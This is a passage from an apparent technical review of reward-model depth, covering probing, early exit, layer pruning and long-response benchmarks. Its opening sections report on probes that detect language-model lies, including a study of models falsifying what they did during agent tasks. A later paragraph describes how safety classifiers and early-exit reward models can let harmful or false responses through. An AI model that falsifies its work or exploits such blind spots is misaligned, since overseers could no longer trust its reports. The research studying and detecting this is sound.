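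The fresh probes give a better idea of what is readable. Three of the four kinds of lie are almost as easy to detect at 20 per cent depth as at 66 per cent. The exception is choosing a wrong answer, where AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.82. This is the only test about facts of the outside world, so a detector may need to work out which answer is right. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one model at two depths, and Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests. It is also unclear whether the probes with perfect scores detected lying or something else that differed between the two classes.

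The results also depended on the training examples. At the lower layer, training on exaggerations worked best for detecting false claims about the model itself, while training on omissions worked best for detecting denials of hazardous knowledge. At the deeper layer, training on fabrications worked best for false claims about the model. Training on a mix of all the types was never best. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in their performance, far more than the choice of layer. Differences in prompts and data may therefore explain why two experiments find different best layers for honesty.

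*AgentDecept* (2026) comes closer to reward modelling because the probed model reads another model's possible deception, as a reward model does. The paper used GLM-4.7-Flash to read records of tasks that Gemini had carried out, and probed its layer 27. For falsification, the probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of cases when false alarms were limited to 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when they were limited to 1 per cent. A high AUROC is more reassuring for a reward model that only has to rank two responses than for one that must choose the best of many, where a few badly overrated responses can win.

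### Correctness or difficulty

Of all the probes in this section, the one for correctness is least affected by depth. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate Qwen3-4B's expected reward on mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. They wanted to stabilise reinforcement learning, which works better with an estimate of how well the policy usually does on a problem. The table shows the correlation between the probe's estimates and the measured average reward, using hidden states from different layers.

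| Layer | 1 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 25 | 33 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.807 | 0.821 | 0.814 | 0.828 | 0.834 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.827 |

There are two reasons to doubt that the first layer contains nearly all the information about correctness that the network produces, although the probe results suggest it does.

Besides the hidden states, the probe received the policy's average uncertainty about its next token, which comes from the top of the network. Choi and colleagues changed the layer and held the other inputs fixed, so the "layer 1" estimate apparently still drew on all the layers. Uncertainty alone gives a correlation of 0.780. It therefore explains 61 per cent of the variance (the square of the correlation), compared with 65 per cent for the layer 1 version and 70 per cent for layer 19. Most of the curve's height does not depend on the layer tested.

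Choi and colleagues trained the probe to predict the average reward of other responses to the same problem, which measures how difficult the problem is for that policy, not whether a particular response is correct. Two responses to one problem have almost the same target even if one is right and the other wrong, and a reward model needs to tell them apart.

However, difficulty can't be fully predicted from the problem alone. Hidden states from the prompt gave a correlation of only 0.569, compared with 0.821 for those from the end of the policy's reasoning and 0.494 for response length. Reasoning about a hard problem may contain more hesitation or unfinished work, and early layers could detect some of that from the words. This would explain why they do well even if they don't check any mathematics.

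Problem difficulty could also explain why Guo and colleagues' probes were about 80 per cent accurate at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model solved 47 per cent of the problems in their main test on the same dataset, so a constant guess would probably have been right only a little over half the time. But if the model solved half the problems 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time, a probe that detected only which half a problem belonged to would be 80 per cent accurate without using any information from the solution.

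Best-of-N sampling removes this shortcut because all the candidates answer the same problem. SWIFT, the linear reward function that Guo and colleagues built from the policy's hidden states, can still distinguish them. Using SWIFT to choose among 64 responses raised the policy's accuracy on MATH from 47.2 to 62.6 per cent. A version that used only the policy's final next-token scores reached 55.8 per cent, so the hidden states added useful information that those scores didn't readily provide.

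Guo and colleagues then restricted SWIFT to layers 16, 24, 28 and 32. Its average accuracy over three mathematics datasets was 74.5 per cent, compared with 74.6 with all layers. SWIFT therefore doesn't need direct access to the lower half of the network. Truncation removes the upper layers, but this test kept the last layer, which depends on every layer below it. Restricting SWIFT to layers 1 to 16 would test truncation without letting problem difficulty raise the accuracy.

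In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found signs of expected reward in even lower layers. They trained probes on layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether it would solve a problem, and fewer than 1 per cent of the entries in the hidden state were enough. They trained the probes to keep their estimates consistent from one token to the next, because a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed properties of the question. But their main test took the estimate before the model had written anything, when only the question was available, so it still measured expected difficulty. In further tests at the end of the response, AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

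To test whether the network uses these entries, they set the top 1 per cent to zero in a smaller Qwen model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across layers 2 to 5. Zeroing a random 1 per cent instead left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. Zeroing the top 1 per cent in layer 2 changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points.

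Those entries clearly matter for mathematics, but perhaps not because they encode an estimate of success. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen entries may overlap with those that have unusually large values. Removing such entries could disrupt later layers regardless of what a probe can read from them.

### Which curve fits the hypothesis

Boxo and colleagues' honesty probes were near chance in the early layers, best in the middle, and worse in the top third of the network. Moustafa and colleagues found that depth helped with the one kind of lie that required knowledge of the world. These results suggest that honesty requires the middle layers, but they don't suggest that it requires the top third.

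The flat curves for harm and correctness count only weakly against the hypothesis, since style and difficulty could produce them. SARM's results on RewardBench 2 are a stricter test because the reward model had to choose among responses to the same prompt. The 10-layer version's score fell much more in Math than in Safety. A probing experiment could check whether that difference exists before any retraining. It would need pairs of responses to the same prompt, written in the same style, that differ only in a factual error, a misleading claim or a harmful implication. Each of these three differences would get its own newly trained probe at every layer of the same backbone.

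## Early exit and layer removal in language models

Most research on what upper layers do concerns ordinary language models. Researchers have read these models' answers from intermediate layers or removed up to half of their layers, then checked which abilities remained. Factual knowledge usually survives better than mathematical reasoning, as the hypothesis about shallow reward models would predict. But because a reward model scores answers instead of writing them, the results that carry over best come from tests in which the language model wrote at most one token.

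### Reading an answer early

A language model's last step multiplies the top hidden state by an output matrix, W_out, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that step to a lower layer:

logits at layer l = W_out Norm(h_l)

Like Nadaf's Reward Lens, it can miss an answer that a lower layer stores along a different direction. The tuned lens, from Belrose, Furman and colleagues' *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), corrects for this by fitting a linear map for each layer:

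logits at layer l = W_out Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to reproduce the model's own final output, whether or not that output is correct. The tuned lens therefore shows how early the model's answer settles, which is different from how early a correct answer becomes readable.

To build trained exits, developers attach a classifier to each layer and train all the classifiers to predict the correct answer on labelled examples, usually along with the backbone. Zeng, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *ConsistentEE*, describe a common loss that gives layer i a weight of i because shallow classifiers have less capacity. When they trained exits this way on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the classifiers at the first three layers did worse than guessing.

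A rule then determines when an input leaves. Under a confidence rule, it leaves at the first layer where the classifier gives one answer a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. Under an agreement rule, it leaves once several classifiers in a row give the same answer. ConsistentEE instead trains a small network at each layer to choose whether to stop. The training penalises late exits, but less for hard examples. Zeng and colleagues define an example's hardness by the first layer from which every classifier, up to the top layer, gets it right. On RTE, no example left before layer 5.

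### Recall and reasoning after layer removal

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block, they measured the angle between the last token's hidden states before and after it. A small angle means the block changes the hidden state little. Deep blocks had the smallest angles, except for those that included the final layer. After removing a block, they briefly retrained the model on web text to correct the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap.

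As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Llama 2 models reached this drop after losing 45 to 55 per cent of their layers, Mistral 7B after losing 35 per cent and Qwen models after losing about 20 per cent. But removing any layers made Llama 2 70B worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Gromov and colleagues suggested that shallow layers store knowledge and deep layers are more important for reasoning.

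Newer studies report results for the two abilities side by side. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from four models and retrained them on answers written by the full models. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after removal.

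| Model | Layers removed | Retrained | Recall (MMLU) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | Yes | 67.9 → 66.8 | GSM8K: 79.3 → 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25% | Yes | 56.9 → 51.4 | GSM8K: 59.8 → 15.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | Yes | 61.6 → 55.9 | GSM8K: 46.1 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% | Yes | 74.1 → 40.4 | GSM8K: 89.4 → 29.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10% | No | Falls gradually | AIME 2024: falls to near zero |

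Qwen2.5 is an exception because it lost about as large a share of its performance on MMLU as on GSM8K. It kept 31 per cent of its margin over guessing on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent, and 33 per cent of its GSM8K score. When Shrestha and colleagues instead removed whichever layer did least harm at each step, it scored about 52 per cent on both tests. The choice of layers to remove can therefore matter as much as the kind of ability tested.

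Retraining can matter even more. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) removed the quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers that changed the hidden state least. They retrained the remaining model on a standard set of instructions and answers, and it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing. Shrestha and colleagues used the same selection rule and the same instructions, but trained on the full model's own answers, and their model scored 65.7 per cent. The two teams may have removed slightly different layers, because they applied the rule to different texts. Even so, a low score after layers are removed doesn't prove that the remaining layers can't do the task, and the same is true for truncated reward models.

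More retraining didn't fully restore mathematical ability, though. Shrestha and colleagues retrained every weight of the cut Llama model on GSM8K's training problems, and its accuracy peaked at 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 for the full model. For the cut Qwen model, ten times as much general training data raised GSM8K accuracy from 29.4 to 47.9 per cent but lowered scores on summarisation and one of two programming tests.

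### The last quarter of the layers

In one experiment close to truncation, Lu and colleagues removed the last quarter of a model's layers, then retrained it with small added weight matrices. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, including the share of its original margin over guessing that the model kept.

| Test | Full model | Last quarter removed | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (a Chinese version of MMLU) | 55.5 | 54.5 | 97% |
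| MMLU | 67.9 | 63.4 | 90% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 80.0 | 70.0 | 67% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.8 | 61.7 | 65% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.8 | 39.9 | 55% |
| WinoGrande (who or what a word refers to) | 74.0 | 62.4 | 52% |
| HellaSwag | 59.1 | 40.1 | 44% |

Scores fell more on the harder science questions than on the easier ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference is small compared with the sampling error. The drops on the other benchmarks don't follow difficulty. Scores barely fell on MMLU, which includes university-level questions, and fell most on HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

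The test formats may explain this better. In MMLU and CMMLU, the model only has to give the right letter, A to D, the highest probability. In the other tests, the evaluation compares the probabilities of whole answers or sentence endings, so any general damage to word prediction affects the score. A reward model doesn't predict words, so it might avoid much of that damage.

### Writing an answer and recognising one

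In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested each model on the same MMLU questions in different formats. When they compared the probabilities of the listed options, only removing one of the first few layers hurt performance much. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle or deep layers also caused large losses. A reward model scores a given response, which is more like comparing the listed options than generating an answer.

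Mathematics still needed somewhat more depth in the first format. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, removing a layer lowered Llama's score by at most six percentage points, but the losses extended into the middle layers. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer lowered it by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late one made almost no difference.

That last result comes from removing one layer at a time, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that removing the last eight layers lowered HellaSwag accuracy by 19 points. When a single layer is missing, the others can compensate, so the harm from removing several layers isn't the sum of the harms from removing each one. For example, in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026), layers 27 and 10 did the least harm when removed separately, but removing 10 and 11 together did slightly less harm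 than removing 27 and 10. Truncation removes many layers at once, so single-layer experiments probably understate its effect.

Removing individual weights throughout a network also damages a model's ability to write an answer more than its ability to recognise one. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero and looked at questions the full model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from a list. The pruned model could answer 39 per cent of these questions in Swahili, and 12 per cent in English, only by choosing from the list. In such cases the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth, just too low for the model to produce it. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the model wrote "the 15th century" but still picked "Around 1427" from the options. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability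 to recognise the answer as well.

Removing layers can also disrupt long reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B fell into word-for-word loops on 10 per cent of problems when intact, 40 per cent without one layer and every problem without two. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops but didn't restore the model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes models with weights removed that reach the correct answer but keep generating text. Such failures could affect a reward model that reasons in writing before giving a score, but not one that returns a score immediately.

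Shrestha and colleagues provide the best evidence that removing layers damages more than a model's ability to generate text. They gave Qwen2.5 7B arithmetic problems with one-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked whether the correct digit had the highest probability. Accuracy fell from 96 to 37 per cent when they removed a quarter of the layers, and retraining raised it to only 74 per cent. In a similar test, where the model had to supply one missing closing bracket, accuracy fell from 85 to 40 per cent and recovered to 49.5 per cent after retraining. Both tests required only one symbol of output, so a truncated reward model could have the same difficulty checking a calculation or the structure of a program.

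They also had another model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the full Qwen model and 100 from the cut and retrained one. Logic errors made up about two-thirds of both samples, while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. Because the cut model got far more problems wrong, logic errors rose from about 7 in every 100 problems to about 47, and pure calculation errors rose from 1 or 2 to about 16. Some of the logic errors may come from writing long solutions, which the one-symbol tests don't involve.

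### Whether harder problems use more layers

Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that Llama 3.1 models need later layers for harder problems, as would be expected if a network solved a problem one step per layer. They skipped one layer at a time for the early part of a text and measured how much this changed the network's computations on the later part. They averaged the layers' positions, weighting each layer by its effect. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of linked facts needed to answer a question.

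In another test, they replaced one token's hidden state with an average, uninformative one and recorded the highest layer at which this still changed the answer. In an arithmetic problem with several steps, all the numbers mattered until about halfway up the network and hardly at all after that, although the numbers used in the last step should have mattered for longest.

This is evidence against a simple link between difficulty and depth, but it doesn't show that the upper half is dispensable. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping an upper layer changed the model's current prediction about as much as skipping a lower one. They also found that deeper models tended to perform better across 132 open language models, even after controlling for other differences in scale. A hard judgement might therefore depend on the upper layers to make a final adjustment between close alternatives, even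 if the network does no extra steps there.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared layers on 32 tasks that use text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning for purposes such as search and classification. They found that intermediate layers often gave better embeddings than the final one. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) cites work in which stopping at an earlier layer reduced performance only slightly on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

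A scoring head receives something closer to an embedding than to a written answer, so these results help explain why half-depth reward models work. However, the results come mostly from tests of topic and similarity, and a false answer can be very similar to a true one.

### When late layers mislead and when they help

Later layers can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models classification tasks with a few worked examples, some of which had false labels. At early layers, the logit lens gave similar accuracy whether the labels were true or false. Beyond a certain layer, accuracy with false labels fell, so reading the answer from an earlier layer was more accurate. They traced part of the effect to attention heads in late layers that copied the false labels, and disabling these heads reduced it.

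*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) relies on late layers to make answers more factual. The method scores each plausible next token by how much its probability grows between an earlier layer and the last:

score = log p_last − log p_early

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". In this invented example, Sydney's probability rises from 0.40 at an earlier layer to 0.45 at the last, while Canberra's rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding picks Sydney because its final probability is higher. DoLa compares the two layers, giving Sydney a score of log(0.45/0.40) = 0.12 and Canberra log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39, so it picks Canberra. Chuang and colleagues used DoLa to raise the scores of LLaMA models on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 percentage points.

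The two results are compatible because the late layers added different information in each case. In Halawi and colleagues' experiments, late layers copied false labels from the prompt. DoLa's questions contained no such examples, and late layers strengthened the factual answer. DoLa also needs the last layer, so it doesn't suggest that an early layer is more truthful on its own.

Later experiments support a limited version of DoLa's explanation. Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly all its MMLU accuracy after a quarter of its layers were removed, so those layers can't have been the only source of its factual knowledge. Late layers may instead help the model choose the right answer over close alternatives, which would fit Csordás and colleagues' finding that the upper half of the layers mostly refines the current prediction.

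A reward model could have the copying problem when a user states a falsehood and one response repeats it. If the late layers favour the repetition, a head on an earlier layer might rank the pair more accurately. But preference training changes the late layers and could either strengthen or weaken that tendency.

### How an adaptive-depth reward model would work

An adaptive-depth reward model would have scoring heads at several layers, such as 8, 16 and 32. Each head would learn from the same preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, so each would give a probability that response A beats response B. The model would stop if that probability was above 0.9 or below 0.1, and otherwise continue to the next head. If 60 per cent of pairs stopped at layer 8, 20 per cent at layer 16 and the rest at layer 32, the average depth would be 14.4 layers, less than half the full network.

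This rule works for pairs, but in reinforcement learning a reward model usually scores one response at a time. A single score doesn't indicate confidence, because training depends only on the differences between scores. The model would need another rule, such as stopping when two successive heads give similar scores.

Scores from heads at different layers may not be comparable. If response A exits at layer 8 with a score of 2.0 and response B exits at layer 32 with a score of 1.5, A isn't necessarily better, because training compared scores only within each head. The builder could train the heads to share a scale, or score all responses to a prompt at the same depth.

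An early-exit reward model would make confident mistakes when a shallow cue strongly favors the worse response. Suppose response A answers the Test cricket question correctly but awkwardly, while B is polished and wrong. If the head at layer 8 scores A at −1.2 and B at 1.2, it prefers B with a probability of 0.92, and the model stops. The upper layers, which might have caught the error, never run. If both responses were equally polished, the early head would score them similarly, and the pair would continue to the upper layers. The confidence rule would therefore skip the factual check on the pairs where style and accuracy conflict most.

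Average accuracy could hide these mistakes. Suppose 1,000 pairs exit at layer 8 with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and the head ranks 950 of them correctly. If 40 of the pairs compare a well-written false response with a clumsily written true one, the head could get all 40 wrong and its average confidence would still match its overall accuracy.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models. As they removed more layers, the models' confidence often diverged from their accuracy, even when accuracy stayed high. They kept the MLPs and didn't train new exits, so an adaptive reward model with trained exits might do better, but its builder would have to check the confidence of each head separately.

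The other exit rules have similar weaknesses. Each layer adds only a little to the hidden state, so neighbouring heads may agree because they rely on the same cue. A learned exit can use correct labels to identify hard examples during training, but afterwards it has only the hidden state. If the hidden state at layer 8 doesn't indicate that B is false, the exit network can't identify the pair as one that needs more layers. Two-stage safety classifiers can fail in the same way when the first stage classifies a harmful exchange as harmless.

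As a safeguard, the builder could send a random sample of the pairs the early head scored confidently through the whole network and count how often the final head reverses the early choice. Counting reversals separately for factual accuracy, safety and style would show which judgements need the full depth, and the builder could turn off early exit for those. This check wouldn't reveal errors that both heads make, so the sample would also need some pairs with independently checked labels.

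## Judgements that span a long response

If the hypothesis is right, a shallow reward model should be especially likely to miss a contradiction between the opening and the ending of a long response. The available tests on long inputs compare finished models of different sizes, not one backbone cut at several depths, and 80-layer models often fail them alongside 32-layer models. Most of the tests don't require a model to connect distant passages, so they can't show whether depth matters for that.

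### Long documents in the prompt

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, built Long-RewardBench, a benchmark with long prompts but not long responses. Each item has a question, a document or other context of up to 128,000 tokens, and two or more responses. The reward model must prefer the response that better fits the context. Most of the models they tested are generative and explain their verdicts. An invalid verdict counts as wrong, so scores on pairs can fall well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The table gives accuracy on pairs at four context lengths.

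| Model | Layers | 4K | 16K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 74.9 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 53.9 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, long-context training | 36 | 60.3 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 87.0 |

The two 80-layer models' scores move in opposite directions as the context grows, so depth can't explain the difference between them. Gemma's zeros probably occur because its developers built it for inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B improved greatly without any extra layers. To train it, Tang and colleagues had a strong model judge responses using only the relevant passages, then padded those passages with irrelevant text to make long training examples. A second stage taught Qwen3-8B to give verdicts that matched its explanations.

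Much of that improvement may come from learning to give valid verdicts. The benchmark's mix of tasks also changes with length. Questions about a single document make up 4 per cent of items at 4,000 tokens and 45 per cent at 128,000, which may be why some models do best at the longest length.

A reward model with a scoring head always returns a number, so it can't give an invalid verdict. When Tang and colleagues adapted their training data to two such 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose by only about two points. They suggest that these models were already accurate and that the long-context training set was small.

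### Errors inside long responses

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on responses that averaged about 3,000 tokens and sometimes exceeded 30,000. The best evidence about depth comes from two pairs of models with scoring heads from the Allen Institute for AI. The 80-layer model outscored the 32-layer model by 74.4 to 71.5 in one pair and by 73.9 to 66.5 in the other. On RewardBench 2, where responses are much shorter, the deeper models led by 3.3 and 4.0 points, so their advantage was larger on long responses in only one pair. The models in each pair also differ in width, and a 28-layer Skywork model outscored a 32-layer one from the same series by 74.9 to 71.5.

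In a separate test, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to 100 prompts. They inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of each response and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same place in another copy. They varied the position and response length to produce 7,200 pairs.

The 32-layer Skywork model used as SARM's full-depth comparison stayed fairly accurate as responses grew longer, but it caught errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones. GPT-4o, which gave its verdicts as text, became less accurate with length and did worst on errors in the middle. Huang and colleagues suggest that Skywork's training led it to give more weight to the end of its input, because the two inputs in a preference pair begin with the same prompt. The scoring head's position at the last token could have the same effect, since information about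 an early error has to reach that token.

Neither result measures consistency across the response. A model can detect an inserted falsehood from the sentence itself or nearby text, without comparing it with a claim made thousands of tokens earlier.

Huang and colleagues also sorted 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by response length and trained new reward models on each group. The models with scoring heads did about equally well whichever group they learned from, while the generative models did better after training on longer responses. A lack of long training examples is therefore unlikely to explain why models with scoring heads fail at these lengths.

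### Changed plans and long conversations

Tests of AI agents come closer to measuring broken commitments. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories, records of an agent's messages, its use of software tools and the results. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan to the one that followed the new instructions. Judges also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a trajectory if the earlier turns had gone well. Wang and colleagues don't report how often these failures occurred.

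Deeper models didn't clearly do better. On the 73 hardest planning tasks with several user turns, a 32-layer reward model scored 66.2 per cent, an 80-layer one 65.0 and a 46-layer one 49.1. On the 51 safety pairs, all six models with scoring heads scored between 49 and 59 per cent, which is close to chance. Human annotators, however, agreed strongly about which trajectory in these pairs was better.

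Wang and colleagues also report a sharp fall in accuracy above 32,000 tokens, with several judges dropping below chance. That result probably rests on few examples. Their longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens and most are far shorter, so only the combined length of two trajectories could exceed 32,000 tokens.

One other result does look like an effect of depth. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge how well another model maintained its notes during a long task. In the dialogue tasks, the worse set of notes came from skipping updates for some turns of a very long conversation. The table compares Qwen3 models on these tasks and on reasoning about long documents.

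| Model | Layers | Dialogue | Long-document reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 41.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 42.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 46.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 52.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | 58.4 | 62.3 |

Dialogue scores rise with the number of layers, and the two 36-layer models score almost the same despite differing in size. Scores on long documents show no steady trend. This roughly fits the hypothesis, because judging the notes requires following changes over a conversation. But the deeper models are also wider, and several scores are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Invalid verdicts count as wrong here too, so larger models may score higher because they follow the required format more often. Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 layers, scored only 51.0 on dialogue. These judges also write explanations, which can make up for missing layers.

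### Labels that rarely depend on the ending

Training data may explain why reward models of every depth struggle with long responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the opening part of each response, keeping the original preference labels, and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows scores as percentages.

| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
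|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| SHP, written by people | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 67.1 |

Removing half of each response did almost no harm overall. This was also true on SHP, so the pattern isn't limited to text written by language models. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, keeping half of each response changed accuracy from 87 to 88 per cent on honesty and from 85 to 84 per cent on truthfulness. Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. With the Skywork data, halving the responses lowered the chat score from 80.7 to 73.2 and raised the reasoning score from 70.4 to 77.7.

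These results could mean that the endings add little information about the labels, perhaps because a response that starts well usually continues well. They could also mean that the reward model was unable to use the endings. Qi and colleagues used Gemma-2B, which has only 18 layers, so their experiment can't fully distinguish between these explanations.

Results from a much deeper model support the first one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trained a 64-layer model on the Skywork data to give useful scores partway through a response. The model picked the preferred response 88.9 per cent of the time from the first half and 93.6 per cent from the whole, so even at this depth the second half added less than five percentage points.

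Labels like these provide little training signal for long-range judgement. Suppose the opening determines the label in 95 of every 100 pairs, and the other five depend on whether the ending contradicts it. A model that judges the openings perfectly and guesses on the other five would score 97.5 per cent. A model that also detected every contradiction would score only 2.5 points higher, so a test set with the same kind of labels would barely distinguish the two, whatever their depth.

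Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may raise benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value. A response can begin with an accurate summary and end with a false claim, and a reward model trained only on openings gets no examples of such endings.

### Scores before the last token

Ordinary training applies the preference loss only to the score at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports that ordinary reward models picked the preferred response 84 to 94 per cent of the time when scored at the end of the response, but only 48 to 60 per cent of the time when scored at the midpoint. As with the Reward Lens at lower layers, poor accuracy at the midpoint may mean only that training never fitted the head to the hidden states there.

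Temporally coherent reward modelling, the method that the paper introduces, trains the intermediate scores as well. Let r_k be the score after token k and r_K the score at the end. The method adds two penalties to the usual loss:

lookahead penalty = Σ (r_k − r_K)²
smoothness penalty = Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)²

In both, training treats the later score as a fixed target, so the earlier score moves towards it. Each intermediate score should approach the average final score of responses that begin the same way, because an average minimises squared error. If half of those responses end with a score of 2 and half with −1, the best intermediate score is 0.5.

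This training raised midpoint accuracy to between 58 and 89 per cent without adding layers, and barely changed final accuracy. The deepest model had the highest midpoint accuracy, but a 40-layer model came within 0.2 points of it, and a 32-layer Llama model beat two 36-layer Qwen models.

The intermediate scores can show where a reward model detects an error. In one example, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8. The coherent model's score fell sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered over the later, correct numbers. In a longer response, correct text after a broken commitment might similarly raise the score again and hide the failure.

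Coherent scores don't necessarily improve judgement of the whole response. On RewardBench 2, the method raised the Llama model's overall score from 67.3 to 68.1 but lowered the 40-layer Qwen model's from 72.2 to 71.1. The training responses had at most 1,024 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about contradictions thousands of tokens apart.

More detailed labels may help more than a larger backbone. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Two process reward models built on the same 28-layer backbone, but trained on different step-by-step labels, scored 56.5 and 73.5. An 80-layer model from the same series as the better one scored 78.3. Changing the training data added 17 points, and the much larger backbone added about five more. Mathematical solutions are a special case, but judging them does require a model to check whether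 each step follows from earlier ones.

### Separating four causes of failure

A reward model might miss a distant contradiction for any of four reasons:

- It has too few layers to connect the relevant statements. Two statements that conflict directly should need little depth, while a chain such as the village example needs more.
- Its backbone has had too little training on long texts to use information from so far back.
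- The head reads only the last token, and information about an early statement doesn't reach it in a usable form.
- The preference labels seldom depend on long-range consistency, so training never teaches the model to judge it.

Telling these causes apart would require responses in which no single sentence shows which response is preferred. For example, an itinerary might promise a three-day or a four-day trip at the start and mention "the third and final day" or "the fourth and final day" near the end. The preferred response is the one whose ending matches its opening. If both trip lengths are equally common, each ending appears equally often in preferred and rejected responses, so a model that judges the ending alone does no better than chance.

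The test set would vary the length of the response, the distance between the conflicting statements and the number of statements needed to connect them. It would also include sentences that are false on their own, placed at the same positions. A model that detects these but misses the contradictions can use information from that far back but isn't comparing the statements.

The experimenter would then cut one 32-layer backbone to 8, 12, 16 and 24 layers, keep a full version, and train a reward model on each. Three other choices would vary independently: whether the backbone gets extra training on long texts, whether the head reads only the last token or all of them, and whether the preference data includes contradiction pairs. A head that reads all tokens should learn how much weight to give each one, since plain averaging worked badly in some harm probes. Five depths and three two-way choices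 give 40 models, and each possible cause would lead to a different result among them.

| Cause | Change that should help | Errors that should be most common without it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | Keeping more layers | Contradictions that depend on many linked statements |
| Limited context training | Training the backbone on long texts | Both kinds of error in the longest responses |
| Reading one final token | A head that draws on all tokens | Both kinds of error near the start |
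| Labels that don't test the ability | Adding contradiction pairs | Contradictions at every depth, even direct ones |

With 1,000 test pairs for each condition, the standard error of a model's accuracy would be at most 1.6 percentage points, and repeating the training would show how much results vary between runs. The choices need testing together because one can hide the effect of another. If the preference data contains no contradiction pairs, all five depths might score near 50 per cent, and depth would seem irrelevant even though it might matter for models trained to detect contradictions.

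## Reward models of different sizes, and reward models that reason before scoring

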